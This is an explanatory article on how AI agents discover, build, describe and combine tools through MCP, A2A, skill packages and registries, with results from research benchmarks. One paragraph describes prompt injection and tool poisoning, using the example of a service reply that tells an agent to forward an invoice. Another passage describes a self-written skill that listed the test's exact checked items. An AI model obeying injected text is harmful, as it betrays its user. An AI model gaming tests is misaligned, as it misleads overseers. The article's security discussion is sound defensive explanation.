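# How AI agents find, build and combine one another's tools: registries, capability descriptions and protocols

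## What agents need in order to use one another's capabilities

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans, calls tools and acts over several steps towards a goal. A tool is a function with declared inputs and outputs that the agent can call, such as a calculator, a database query or a program that sends email. Many agents now depend on tools that strangers wrote, and some hand whole tasks to agents that strangers run. To do either, an agent needs information on what the service does, where to reach it, what to send it and what it will return. The infrastructure for this consists of machine-readable descriptions, searchable registries of these descriptions, protocols for calling a tool or handing over a task, and isolated environments for running other people's code.

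A capability is anything an agent can obtain from outside itself, such as a tool, another agent's service, or a skill package. A skill package is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a procedure.

A small importer, for example, might order 500 bicycle helmets from a factory abroad and want to know how much customs duty it will owe. Its agent can read the order, search the company's email and fill in a spreadsheet, but it has no tool for looking up duty rates. The duty depends on the tariff code for helmets, the country of origin, the declared value and the rate in force when the goods arrive. The language model may well produce a plausible rate from its training data, but that rate may be out of date by then. Some service probably has the current rate, but nobody has configured the agent to use it. Finding a suitable capability in this situation is called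 discovery.

### What happens in a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes how the model lists the steps and the user has to carry them out by opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email.

To let a model use tools, the application around it adds a list of available tools to the model's input. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally defines the tool's inputs. When the model needs a tool, it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and input values. The application carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then answers the user or makes another request. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather lookup with one required input, a location. A call with "New York" returns the temperature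 and cloud cover as text. Some failures are also returned as text. For example, if the model requests a departure date in the past, it receives an error message with the reason and can correct the date and try again.

The model picks a tool by its description, usually without seeing the code behind it, and whatever the tool returns enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. For example, if a duty-rate service ended its answer with a line telling the reader to forward the supplier's invoice to a certain address, the importer's agent might do it. In tool poisoning, the hostile line is in the tool's own description, so the agent can read it before calling any tool. The protocol's maintainers advise that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but their Model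 Context Protocol overview states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so whoever builds the application has to do so.

### Why wiring each pair by hand fails

Suppose *n* client programs use *m* services, each with its own interface. Each pair of client and service needs a connector, which is code that translates between the two, so the total can reach *n* × *m*. If everyone adopts one protocol, each client and each service implements it once, for a total of *n* + *m* implementations. For ten agents and fifty services, that is 60 implementations instead of 500 connectors. Adding another service then requires one new implementation instead of ten new connectors. Agents that delegate to one another can act as either client or service, so *N* agents form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty agents form 190 pairs.

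In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), Anthropic said it started the protocol, the first of the two that matter most here, because every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Its designers took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which did a similar job for code editors and programming languages. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) makes the same complaint about agents, saying that engineers in supply chain and finance had to write integration code for each pairing and start again with each new vendor.

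These accounts come from organisations that promote the protocols, and they don't measure the hours saved. *n* × *m* is an upper limit, since few agents need every service, and with two clients and two services, *n* × *m* and *n* + *m* both equal four. A shared protocol also standardises only the form of the exchange, so a description can still be false or a duty rate out of date.

A more serious objection is that agents now write code well enough to produce a connector on demand. Even when Anthropic launched the protocol, it said that its model at the time was good at building servers for it quickly. If connectors take almost no effort to write, needing 500 of them may not matter much. But somebody still has to repair them when the services change and review new code that handles passwords. An agent also cannot write a connector to a service it has not found. *Externalization in LLM Agents*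 (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how builders move work out of the model and into the software around it, argues that interactions with outside tools and agents remain brittle when they rely on free-form prompting alone. It describes protocols as machine-readable contracts that set fixed rules for discovery, calls, delegation and permissions. The objection does hold for one-off jobs, because an agent that needs one well-documented service once may do better to write the connector than to wait for the provider to adopt a standard.

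### Using a tool and delegating to an agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets an agent use tools and data offered by a server. An MCP server is a program that runs on the user's machine or elsewhere on the network. The agent's application contains a client that gets a list of tools from the server and calls them. Model Context Protocol's introduction for newcomers compares MCP to a USB-C port, a single socket that fits many devices. In the helmet case, a customs-data company might run an MCP server with a tool that takes a tariff code and a country of origin and returns a percentage. The importer's agent would have to work out the right code, call the tool and do the multiplication.

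A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, is the open protocol through which one agent delegates a task to another whose internals it cannot see. In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) call the agent that formulates the task the client agent and the one that carries it out the remote agent. The task may take seconds or, where people are involved, days. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file containing its identity, its capabilities and how to reach it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, explains that the remote agent is "opaque" in that the client agent can see only the card, a task number and the states the task passes through, and not the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. In the helmet example, the remote agent might belong to a customs broker. The importer's agent would send the order with a request in ordinary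 language, perhaps answer a question about the shells' material, and receive a finished calculation.

Agents use MCP to call tools and A2A to delegate work to other agents, and one job can involve both. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* illustrates this with an imaginary garage staffed by agents. A customer reports a rattling noise over A2A, and the shop manager's agent asks for a video. The mechanic's agent then calls a diagnostic scanner over MCP with the vehicle's number, and later uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent about a part.

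The boundary between calling a tool and delegating to an agent is not sharp. Like a remote agent, a tool hides its workings, and a provider can put a language model behind it. An MCP tool can reply that it needs more information, and an official extension covers long-running operations. The A2A project has also suggested that a remote agent could offer its simpler skills as MCP tools. The remaining difference is who plans the work. An agent that calls a tool chooses the steps and fills in every input, while an agent that delegates states the outcome it wants and leaves the steps to the other agent. If the helmets are classified under the wrong tariff code, the error lies with the importer's agent if it called a tool, and with the broker's agent if the work was delegated.

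### The stages of a capability's life

Between the first line of code and the importer's finished spreadsheet, a capability can pass through eight stages.

1. Build: a programmer, or another agent, writes the service that looks up duty rates.
2. Describe: the provider writes a capability contract, the machine-readable description of what the service does, what it takes and returns, where it is and how to authenticate.
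3. List: the provider enters the contract in a registry, or leaves it at a web address where programs know to look.
4. Choose: the importer's agent searches, finds several candidates that all promise duty rates, and has to settle on one.
5. Verify: the agent checks that the service really belongs to the company named in the listing. The service, for its part, may need to check that the agent is entitled to act for the importer.
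6. Hand over: the agent sends the tariff code, or the whole task, and waits for the result.
7. Run: the code executes somewhere. A remote service runs on the provider's machines, but the code in a skill package may run on the importer's, where it belongs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the code can reach.
8. Combine: the duty goes into a calculation of what each helmet costs on arrival, together with a freight quote and an exchange rate from other tools. Feeding the output of one capability into another is composition.

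Some capabilities skip stages. For example, a developer who already knows a good duty service can write its address into the agent's configuration without using a registry. When the stages do follow one another, faults in early stages affect later ones. If the provider's description lists rates for all countries but the service covers only some, the agent chooses badly at the fourth stage, and neither a valid identity nor a secure sandbox will correct that choice.

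### Earlier attempts

Computer scientists worked on most of these stages long before language models. Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) describes how a computer in a cooperating network can get help with a task when it does not know which other machines are free or able to do it. That computer, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task and gives the conditions for taking part, the format for bids and a deadline. Machines that can do the work send bids. The manager awards the contract, and the winner, called the contractor, reports back when it has finished. A contractor can also divide its task and become the manager for the parts. Smith's contribution was to make delegation a mutual choice, in which contractors decide what to bid for and managers decide which bids to accept. The protocol required no registry, and Smith assumed that the machines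 shared a goal.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, defined a directory facilitator in its *Agent Management Specification*. This is a kind of yellow pages where agents register their services and search for those of others. Under the specification, the directory cannot guarantee that its entries are accurate, and a listed agent may refuse a job. Rodriguez (2026), who proposes a new naming system for agents in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, also points out that the design assumes a single platform with its own directory, and that arrangements for sharing entries between platforms scale poorly as more platforms are added.

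In 2000 Ariba, IBM and Microsoft launched UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), a standard for registries in which companies could list web services that other companies' programs might call. Its companion, the Web Services Description Language (WSDL), was a format for files that describe a service's network address, its operations, and the messages each operation takes and returns. Software could use such a file to generate much of the code needed to connect to the service. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public UDDI registries until January 2006, when they closed them, saying the project had achieved its goals. Developers usually explain the closure differently, saying that nobody checked the entries properly, many went out of date, and companies preferred suppliers they already knew. UDDI remained in use mainly inside companies, where someone was responsible for the registry.

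A WSDL file gave a program enough information to form a valid message, but a person still had to find out what the answer meant and write code to use it. A language model reduces this obstacle because it can read a description in ordinary words and act on it. Stale entries and unknown suppliers remain problems.

### From the first releases to the versions of 2026

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and, according to its *A year of open collaboration* (2026), donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out on 12 March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the fifth release of the MCP specification appeared on 28 July 2026 and made each request independent of earlier ones. A2A joined MCP in the Agentic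 AI Foundation on 17 August 2026.

The 2026 changes affected even individual fields. Ghumare, who wrote an early comparison of the two protocols, reports that almost all the field-level detail in the 2025 A2A guides is now wrong, including in that comparison. Under version 1.0, a client agent must state the protocol version with every request. If it omits the version, as a program from 2025 might, the remote agent treats the request as version 0.3 and returns an error if it supports only 1.0.

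## How agents build tools for other agents

The importer's agent could itself build the duty-rate service it lacked. At first, it might find each rate by searching the customs authority's website and reading several pages. After a few orders, it could write a short program that does the lookup, test it, describe it and leave it where other agents can load it. Researchers have tried versions of this since 2023. The results depend heavily on whether the agent can test the tool it builds, and on who uses the tool afterwards.

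### Two systems from 2023

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, used one model to make tools and another to use them. GPT-4, which was strong and expensive at the time, wrote one Python function for each type of task. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, then used the function. To build each function, GPT-4 wrote code that reproduced the answers to three solved examples, then turned three more examples into tests and ran them. It packaged the function with those worked tests to show GPT-3.5 Turbo how to turn a question into a function call.

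On a task of finding a meeting time that suits everyone, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 18.9% when it answered directly after seeing a few examples and 100% with the tool. On logic puzzles about the order of five objects, it scored 66.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 79.7% with the tool. GPT-4 gained less on tasks it already did well, and its score on the puzzles fell from 88.8% to 86.6%. Success also depended heavily on which model built the tool. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in all five attempts to write the puzzle function. The main reason for its failures on the harder tasks was that its functions might work only on the examples it had seen.

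In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft and save what it learned as programs in a library. The agent added a program only after it had run in the game and a second instance of GPT-4 had judged the task complete. For each new task, the agent retrieved the five programs whose descriptions matched best. The researchers then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. It succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but took longer, so the library mainly saved time.

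They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent design running on the same model. AutoGPT had failed all 12 attempts without the library and succeeded in four of 12 with it. The result is modest, but it is early evidence that an agent can benefit from code another agent wrote. Both systems also had the advantage of quick feedback on whether their code worked, which puzzles and games provide but office work rarely does.

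### What a skill package contains

Most recent experiments use skill packages in a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. Each package is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A package for looking up customs duty rates might contain instructions for choosing a tariff code, a script that fetches the rate, and a note on goods that need special treatment.

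Agents load such a package in stages. As Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skill∞*, the agent at first sees only the name and description of each installed package. If it judges one useful for the task, it loads the full instructions, and it opens scripts and reference files when it needs them. An agent can therefore have many packages installed without filling its input with their contents. But a package has no effect if its description doesn't lead the agent to load it.

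Written procedures are meant to make a model more consistent. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model often works out a long procedure afresh each time and does not always arrive at the same steps. The format has spread quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,014,000 public packages in spring 2026, up from about 37,000 in January. Its count excludes duplicates only within each source, so the number of distinct packages may be lower.

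### From a recurring need to a retired package

The table sets out the loop. An agent can run all of it, or share steps with people and with other agents.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a need | Records of past tasks | A decision to build, with a scope | The scope fits only one job |
| Write | The scope, examples, documentation | Instructions, code or both | A wrong assumption becomes a fixed rule |
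| Test | The draft, and tasks with checkable answers | A pass, or errors to fix | The tests are too much like the examples |
| Describe | The tested package | A name and a short description | The description is vague, or promises more than the code does |
| Store or publish | The package and its description | An entry in a library or registry | Near-duplicates pile up |
| Reuse | A new task and the stored entry | A result, and a record of the run | The agent overlooks the package or misapplies it |
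| Repair or retire | Failure reports, news of software changes | A corrected version, or a removal | Nobody notices that the package is out of date |

How much of a task a skill covers can determine whether it helps or harms. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models on three sets of long tasks involving apps, office documents and data analysis. Some agents wrote one skill after each whole task, while others broke the task into parts and wrote one after each part. The agents could retrieve these skills later. Whole-task skills lowered the average success rate by 1.2 points when stored as text and 4.1 when stored as code. Skills for parts raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. A skill for finding the duty rate for a tariff code is more likely to fit the next job than one for preparing the March helmet order.

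To measure this, Feng and colleagues multiplied a score for how closely a skill matches at least one real task by a score for how evenly its relevance spreads over many tasks. Agents did better with the higher-scoring half of a library than with the lower-scoring half. It is less certain that text skills are better than code skills than that small skills are better than large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, scored 77.5% on the app tasks with code skills for parts of tasks and 72.4% with text skills for parts of tasks.

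In the writing step, shorter packages work better. Li and colleagues found that human-written packages of compact or standard length raised pass rates by about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised them by 0.7. The comprehensive group had only five tasks, so the exact figure is unreliable, but longer "detailed" packages also helped less than short ones.

Testing requires answers that can be checked, and an agent at work often has none. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) had the agent look for facts it could check independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the output format promised in a library's documentation. A separate session of the model turned these facts into tests, and the agent revised its package for up to three rounds. The tests covered 88.9% of what the benchmark's hidden tests checked. Tao and colleagues added a reviewer that sees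 the old and new versions and the evidence, but not the builder's reasoning. It rejects a revision that changes nothing of substance or that no agent ever loads. The builder also cannot pass by altering the scoring. The tests should run in a sandbox, because an untested draft may delete files or send data somewhere it shouldn't.

Agents don't load a package if its description is too vague. *From Registry to Repository*, a 2026 study of how people adopt published packages, found that adopters respond by listing the exact situations in which the package should load. If the description overstates what the package can do, like that of the duty service that lists more countries than it covers, an agent loads the package when it shouldn't and gets an error or, worse, a wrong rate. Agents can also create such a mismatch later by updating the instructions but not the script. *SkillScriptBench* (2026)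 tests for this with 350 maintenance tasks, some of which pair a faulty package with a clean version to check whether the repair leaves correct parts alone.

The library that Feng and colleagues used merged or dropped entries with nearly identical descriptions and deleted code that would not load. Someone who owns a whole library can do this, but duplicates are harder to remove across public collections, where they hinder retrieval for every agent that searches. Some published packages are also malicious.

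### How packages go out of date

A package can stop being correct without anyone changing it. If the customs authority moves its rate table to a new address, the duty script may crash, and somebody will notice. But if the old page stays online, the script will keep returning last year's rates.

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could correct outdated packages that describe how to use 57 software projects. It covered 105 new releases, chosen because they had made some of the guidance wrong, so it does not show how often releases do this. The median number of stale lines per release was 92. Each model received the old packages and the official record of the code changes. The score combined the share of stale lines that a model removed or rewrote with the share of its changes that were to stale lines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7%, and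 the worst scored 29.9%. GPT-5.4 removed or rewrote 74.6% of the stale lines, but about 44% of the old lines it changed were not listed as stale.

The researchers told these models that something had changed. On 20 of the hardest releases, they also identified the files that needed attention. The average score rose only from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right files was just part of the difficulty.

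A more targeted approach records what each package relies on, such as a command or a web address, and checks only those assumptions. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) reports no false alarms for this method in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. Telling the repairing agent which assumption had failed raised the success rate of one round of repair from 10% to 78%. Establishing that the whole package is correct still requires running it.

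Retiring a tool requires a rule and someone to apply it. In Unbrowse, a marketplace for packages that call websites' internal interfaces, a program tests the packages' safe, read-only requests every six hours. According to *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026), unreliable packages rank lower in the search results, and packages with confirmed failures disappear until they pass again. The developers were still working on automatic demotion after repeated failures. Most package owners do less. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of packages on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that many changes refine or complete the packages' text, while verification and error recovery remain underdeveloped.

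### An agent that builds for itself

SkillsBench is the usual starting point for studying whether agents can write their own packages. It has 87 tasks in eight domains, each with an automatic test. Li and colleagues ran every task with and without human-written packages on 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls. The packages raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

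The researchers also let agents write the packages for three of the combinations. They gave one session the task and told it to write packages for it, but not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those packages. The pass rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Harness and model | No package | Agent's own package | Human-written package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
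| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents did worse with their own packages than with no packages. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the average loss was only 1.3 points, and the survey *SoK* (2026) gives that earlier figure.

Li and colleagues then read a small sample of the runs to find out why. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs they examined, the solving agent never mentioned the packages, so the contents could have made no difference. In a Claude Code run, the agent spent so long writing the package that it had no time left for the task. Other packages contained errors presented as fact. One script for reading vital signs from radar data had such loose limits that it accepted its own implausible output. The clearest success was also suspect, because the package listed the exact items the test would check.

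So part of the loss comes from the set-up rather than from bad writing. *SkillGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that generate packages, also notes that the agents in SkillsBench wrote each package for a known task and used it at once. The SkillsBench results are therefore weak evidence of how well a package works when an agent reuses it for months.

In later studies, agents tested and revised the packages they wrote. Tao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks, where its pass rate without packages was 45.5%. Packages that it wrote in one go lowered the rate to 42.9%, and human-written ones raised it to 56.4%. The rate reached 60.7% when an agent ran practice trials, diagnosed the failures and revised the package. Results varied widely by subject. In mathematics, the revised packages reached 92.0%, compared with 40.0% for the human-written ones, but in cybersecurity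 they reached 51.4%, compared with 68.6%. In finance, they did slightly worse than no package.

The comparison with human authors is not quite fair, because the agent could see its scores on practice tasks, while the human contributors had written their packages independently of the benchmark. Yan and colleagues gave their agents web access but no scores or answers, and found a smaller but still substantial gain. On an earlier set of SkillsBench tasks, Opus 4.6 passed 25.5% without packages, 43.6% with packages it had written and tested itself, and 44.5% with human-written ones. Packages written in a single pass, without testing, again hurt Opus slightly, but they raised GPT 5.2 from 25.0% to 32.2%. Untested packages are therefore unreliable but not always harmful, and testing and revising them has made the larger difference.

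Neither study follows a package through a long series of different jobs. Feng and colleagues did let agents reuse skills on later tasks, and the average gain was at most 1.9 points. Those agents stored skills from both failed and successful tasks, so better screening might increase the gain.

### An agent that builds for another model

Evidence still supports the division of labour from 2023, in which a strong model builds tools and a cheap one uses them. *SkillRevise* (2026) gave four other models packages that GPT-5.5 had written and revised. The table shows how many of 57 tasks each model solved.

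| Model using the package | No package | GPT-5.5's package | Package revised for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

All four models gained, although the 57 tasks favoured GPT-5.5's packages because GPT-5.5 had succeeded on them. Kimi gained very little. The suggested explanation is that models differ in how well they follow the builder's habits of using tools and checking results. Every model did better with packages revised for it, so borrowing a package and adapting it may be a sensible compromise, at least for an agent that will use it often.

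A weaker model can build packages for a stronger one. *GraphSkillEvo* (2026) used the small GPT-5.4-nano to optimise packages for the larger GPT-5.4. With these packages, GPT-5.4 scored 71.78 on a spreadsheet benchmark, compared with 69.40 with packages optimised on GPT-5.4 itself. It scored only 53.21 with packages transferred from the small model using a rival method, so the building method matters as well as the model. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that packages drawn from several models' records of past work reached 73.1% accuracy, while those drawn from one model's records reached between 36.0% and 59.4%. Records from weaker models transferred better than those from stronger models, possibly because the weaker models' mistakes show what a future user needs to know.

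### An agent that builds for strangers

A stranger's agent may run on a different model, use different software versions, and work in a different field. The tool's builder cannot test for all of these differences and may never learn that the tool failed.

SkillsBench shows that people can write packages that strangers' agents use successfully. Its 16.6-point gain probably overstates what an average public package would do, because the organisers reviewed the packages and rejected tasks on which packages made no measurable difference. Even after this selection, packages lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would do.

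There is less evidence on machine-written packages. In a side experiment by Duan and colleagues, models drafted packages about software projects, and a human expert chose and corrected them. GPT-5.4 then did one job for each of ten projects. Its average score rose from 5.88 out of 10 to 8.68 with the packages, about the same as the 8.64 it reached by reading the projects' source code. This supports having models draft packages and humans check them, but the experiment did not test packages that agents publish on their own.

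In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, however, moving a package for handling PDF files from one professional role to another lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. *From Registry to Repository* found that 53% of adopted packages received no updates after adoption. Many suited only one agent, such as Claude, and much of their later maintenance consisted of rewriting the instructions for other agents, such as Codex.

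None of these experiments tests whether an agent can publish a package unaided and have unrelated agents find it and use it in their own work. The closest are Voyager's library in AutoGPT and the transfers in SkillRevise. In both, researchers gave the material to the new agents, and in SkillRevise those agents also worked on tasks that the builder had already solved. For now, claims about agents supplying one another with tools in an open market are extrapolated from these easier cases.

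### When building a tool pays

Even a good tool can cost more than it saves. Let *c*₀ be the cost of doing a job without the tool, *c*₁ the cost with it, *B* the cost of building and testing, and *n* the number of uses. Building pays when

*n*(*c*₀ − *c*₁) > *B*.

Suppose looking up a duty rate on the customs website costs the importer's agent $0.40, and a tool reduces this to $0.05. Each use saves $0.35. If the tool costs $7 to build and test, it must be used more than 20 times to save money overall.

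Maintenance and undetected errors raise the threshold. Let *R* be the cost of repairs over the tool's life, *q* the additional chance per use of an error that nobody catches, and *L* the average loss from such an error. The condition becomes

*n*(*c*₀ − *c*₁ − *qL*) > *B* + *R*.

With $3.50 of repairs, the tool must be used more than 30 times to save money overall. If it also produces one extra undetected error per hundred uses, at $10 each, the saving per use falls to $0.25 and the threshold rises to 42. If each error instead costs $35, say because the importer underpays duty and is fined, the saving per use disappears and the tool never recovers its cost. A tool that makes fewer errors than the slow method has a negative *q*, which lowers the threshold.

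How often a tool needs repairs often depends more on how much time has passed than on how much it is used. If upkeep costs $0.70 a month and the agent looks up two rates a month, the savings only just cover the upkeep, and the agent never recovers the $7 it spent building the tool. Sharing the tool can solve this. Five importers who need five lookups each would not build it separately, but their 25 combined uses justify building it once. If each of the four borrowers has to spend $1 checking a stranger's code, however, the group needs more than 31 uses.

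Published token counts allow a rough estimate of how many times a package must be used to save as many tokens as it took to optimise. (Tokens are the words or parts of words that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.) The method of Tao and colleagues used about 8.7 million input tokens to optimise one package. In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, an agent needed 51,821 tokens on average with packages and 272,620 when it read the source code, for work of similar quality. If a package that took 8.7 million tokens to optimise saved the same amount per use, about 221,000 tokens, it would break even at about 40 uses. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of package, so the number for any real tool could be several times higher or lower.

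The formula also assumes that the agent can do the job with or without the package. When a package turns failures into successes, the value of those successes belongs on the left-hand side too, and the package may then be worth building for only a few uses.

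## How a capability is described to machines

The instructions in a skill package only have to make sense to the agent that reads them, but a call to a service on someone else's machine must have the form and credentials that the provider's software requires. An MCP tool definition describes one function, a `server.json` file describes the server that offers it, and an Agent Card describes a remote agent. All three use JSON, a text format of named fields and values.

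### An MCP tool definition

A server for duty rates might define its tool as follows.

```json
{
  "name": "get_duty_rate",
  "description": "Get the current UK import duty rate for a product.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "tariff_code": { "type": "string", "minLength": 10, "maxLength": 10 },
      "origin": { "type": "string", "description": "Two-letter country code" }
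    },
    "required": ["tariff_code", "origin"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "rate": { "type": "number" } },
    "required": ["rate"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

A tool's name only has to be unique within its own server. Two servers can each have a tool named `search`, so under the Model Context Protocol, clients that combine several servers should add a prefix to tool names. The protocol's draft marks the description as optional, even though models use it to choose tools. A model may therefore have only a valid tool's name and schema to judge it by.

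The input schema follows JSON Schema, a standard for specifying which fields JSON data must have and what values they may hold. Here, a call with no country of origin or with a nine-character tariff code breaks the schema, and the server has to check for this. The protocol's July 2026 changes let both schemas use every keyword in the 2020-12 edition of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A provider can use these keywords to express alternatives, for example that a call must contain either a tariff code or a description of the goods. Complicated combinations can be slow to check, so the same change introduced limits on the resources used to check them.

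The output schema is optional. If the provider includes one, the server must return structured results that fit it, and the client should check that they do. The server should also send the same result as text, for older clients.

Annotations are hints about a tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four, apart from a display title.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the provider leaves it out |
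|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | true |

A client that follows the defaults assumes that a tool without annotations might delete data, and can ask a person before calling it. But the provider sets the annotations, and a malicious provider can label a destructive tool as read-only. Clients must therefore not trust annotations unless they trust the server that supplies them.

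The client gets all the definitions by sending the server a `tools/list` request. The reply can vary with the caller's permissions, so two agents may see different tools at the same address. It can also include a time limit for reusing the list, which is five minutes in the protocol's example.

### The registry's server.json

The client can request this list only after it has reached the server or installed it. The information it needs to do either is in `server.json`, the format of the official MCP Registry, a central catalogue of public servers. According to Model Context Protocol, the file contains the server's unique name, where to find it, how to run it, and a description and other data for searches.

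For a server that runs elsewhere on the network, the file has a `remotes` field. In an example from Model Context Protocol, a fictional analytics company lists the server's address and a header named `X-API-Key`, marked as required and secret. A client can then prompt the user for a key before connecting. For a server that runs on the user's own machine, a `packages` field lists the public software collection that holds the code, the package's name there and how to communicate with the server. One file can have both fields.

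The registry checks only some of the information in a published file. For packages in npm, a large collection of JavaScript software, Model Context Protocol requires the package to contain the same server name as the file. For a remote server, the registry checks that the publisher controls the name but, according to Model Context Protocol, does not check that the publisher controls the address.

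### An Agent Card for customs duty

An Agent Card combines the description and the address, which MCP keeps separate. The customs broker's card could look like this under A2A v1.0.

```json
{
  "name": "Customs Duty Agent",
  "description": "Classifies goods and calculates UK import duty.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0",
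      "url": "https://grpc.duty.example/a2a" },
    { "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0",
      "url": "https://duty.example/a2a/v1" },
    { "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3",
      "url": "https://duty.example/a2a/v0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "brokerKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
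    }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "brokerKey": { "list": [] } } }
  ],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "import-duty",
      "name": "Import duty calculation",
      "description": "Finds the tariff code for an order and calculates the duty.",
      "tags": ["customs", "tariff", "import duty"],
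      "examples": ["What duty will I owe on 500 bicycle helmets?"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires eight of these fields: the name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, both sets of default modes, and skills. The two security fields are optional, as is a signature that lets a client detect tampering. The `version` at the top is the broker's version number for its agent, while each `protocolVersion` is a version of A2A.

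In the card, `capabilities` covers only optional features of the protocol, such as streaming updates or notifying the client when a long task finishes. Ghumare warns that this field is a promise. This agent's card declares `streaming` as false, so if a client asks it to stream its progress, the agent must return an error. The agent can also offer logged-in clients a fuller card, for instance one that includes skills the broker sells only to existing customers.

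The input and output modes are media types, which are standard labels for data formats. `application/json` means that the client may send JSON, but it doesn't specify which fields the agent expects. This is the largest difference from an MCP tool, which has a schema for its inputs. A2A relies more on agents understanding each other's requests. A client that needs an answer in a fixed form can attach a schema to its message, as in the specification's example of a request for open support tickets with a number and a description for each.

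The security schemes list the kinds of credential that the agent accepts, and the requirements specify which of them a caller needs. A2A supports standard web logins and certificates as well as keys like the one here. The specification is inconsistent about the name of the requirements field, which is `securityRequirements` in its table of fields but the older `security` in its sample card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the v1 definitions, also uses the longer name and gives the nested layout used above.

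### How a client reads the card

Suppose the importer's client supports A2A v1.0 over JSON-RPC, one of the protocol's three standard ways of encoding a call.

1. It fetches the card from `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the broker's domain, or gets it from a registry or its own configuration.
2. Its language model reads the descriptions, tags and examples, and judges that the `import-duty` skill fits the job.
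3. It checks that it can send one of the input formats and read the output format.
4. It goes through `supportedInterfaces` from the top, because the order is the provider's order of preference. It cannot use the gRPC entry, so it takes the second.
5. It obtains a key from the broker by some other route, since the card describes the credential but does not supply it.
6. It sends the order to the second address, with the key and a header that gives the protocol version as 1.0.

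The provider must offer the same functions through every interface, so a client that takes the second entry can still use all of them. However, the specification's rule for this step is to select the first entry whose encoding the client supports, with no mention of the version. A client that supports only version 0.3 over JSON-RPC would therefore stop at the second entry, which has the right encoding but the wrong version. It must check both to reach the third. An unmodified client from 2025 may fail before this step, because it looks for a single `url` field that v1.0 removed.

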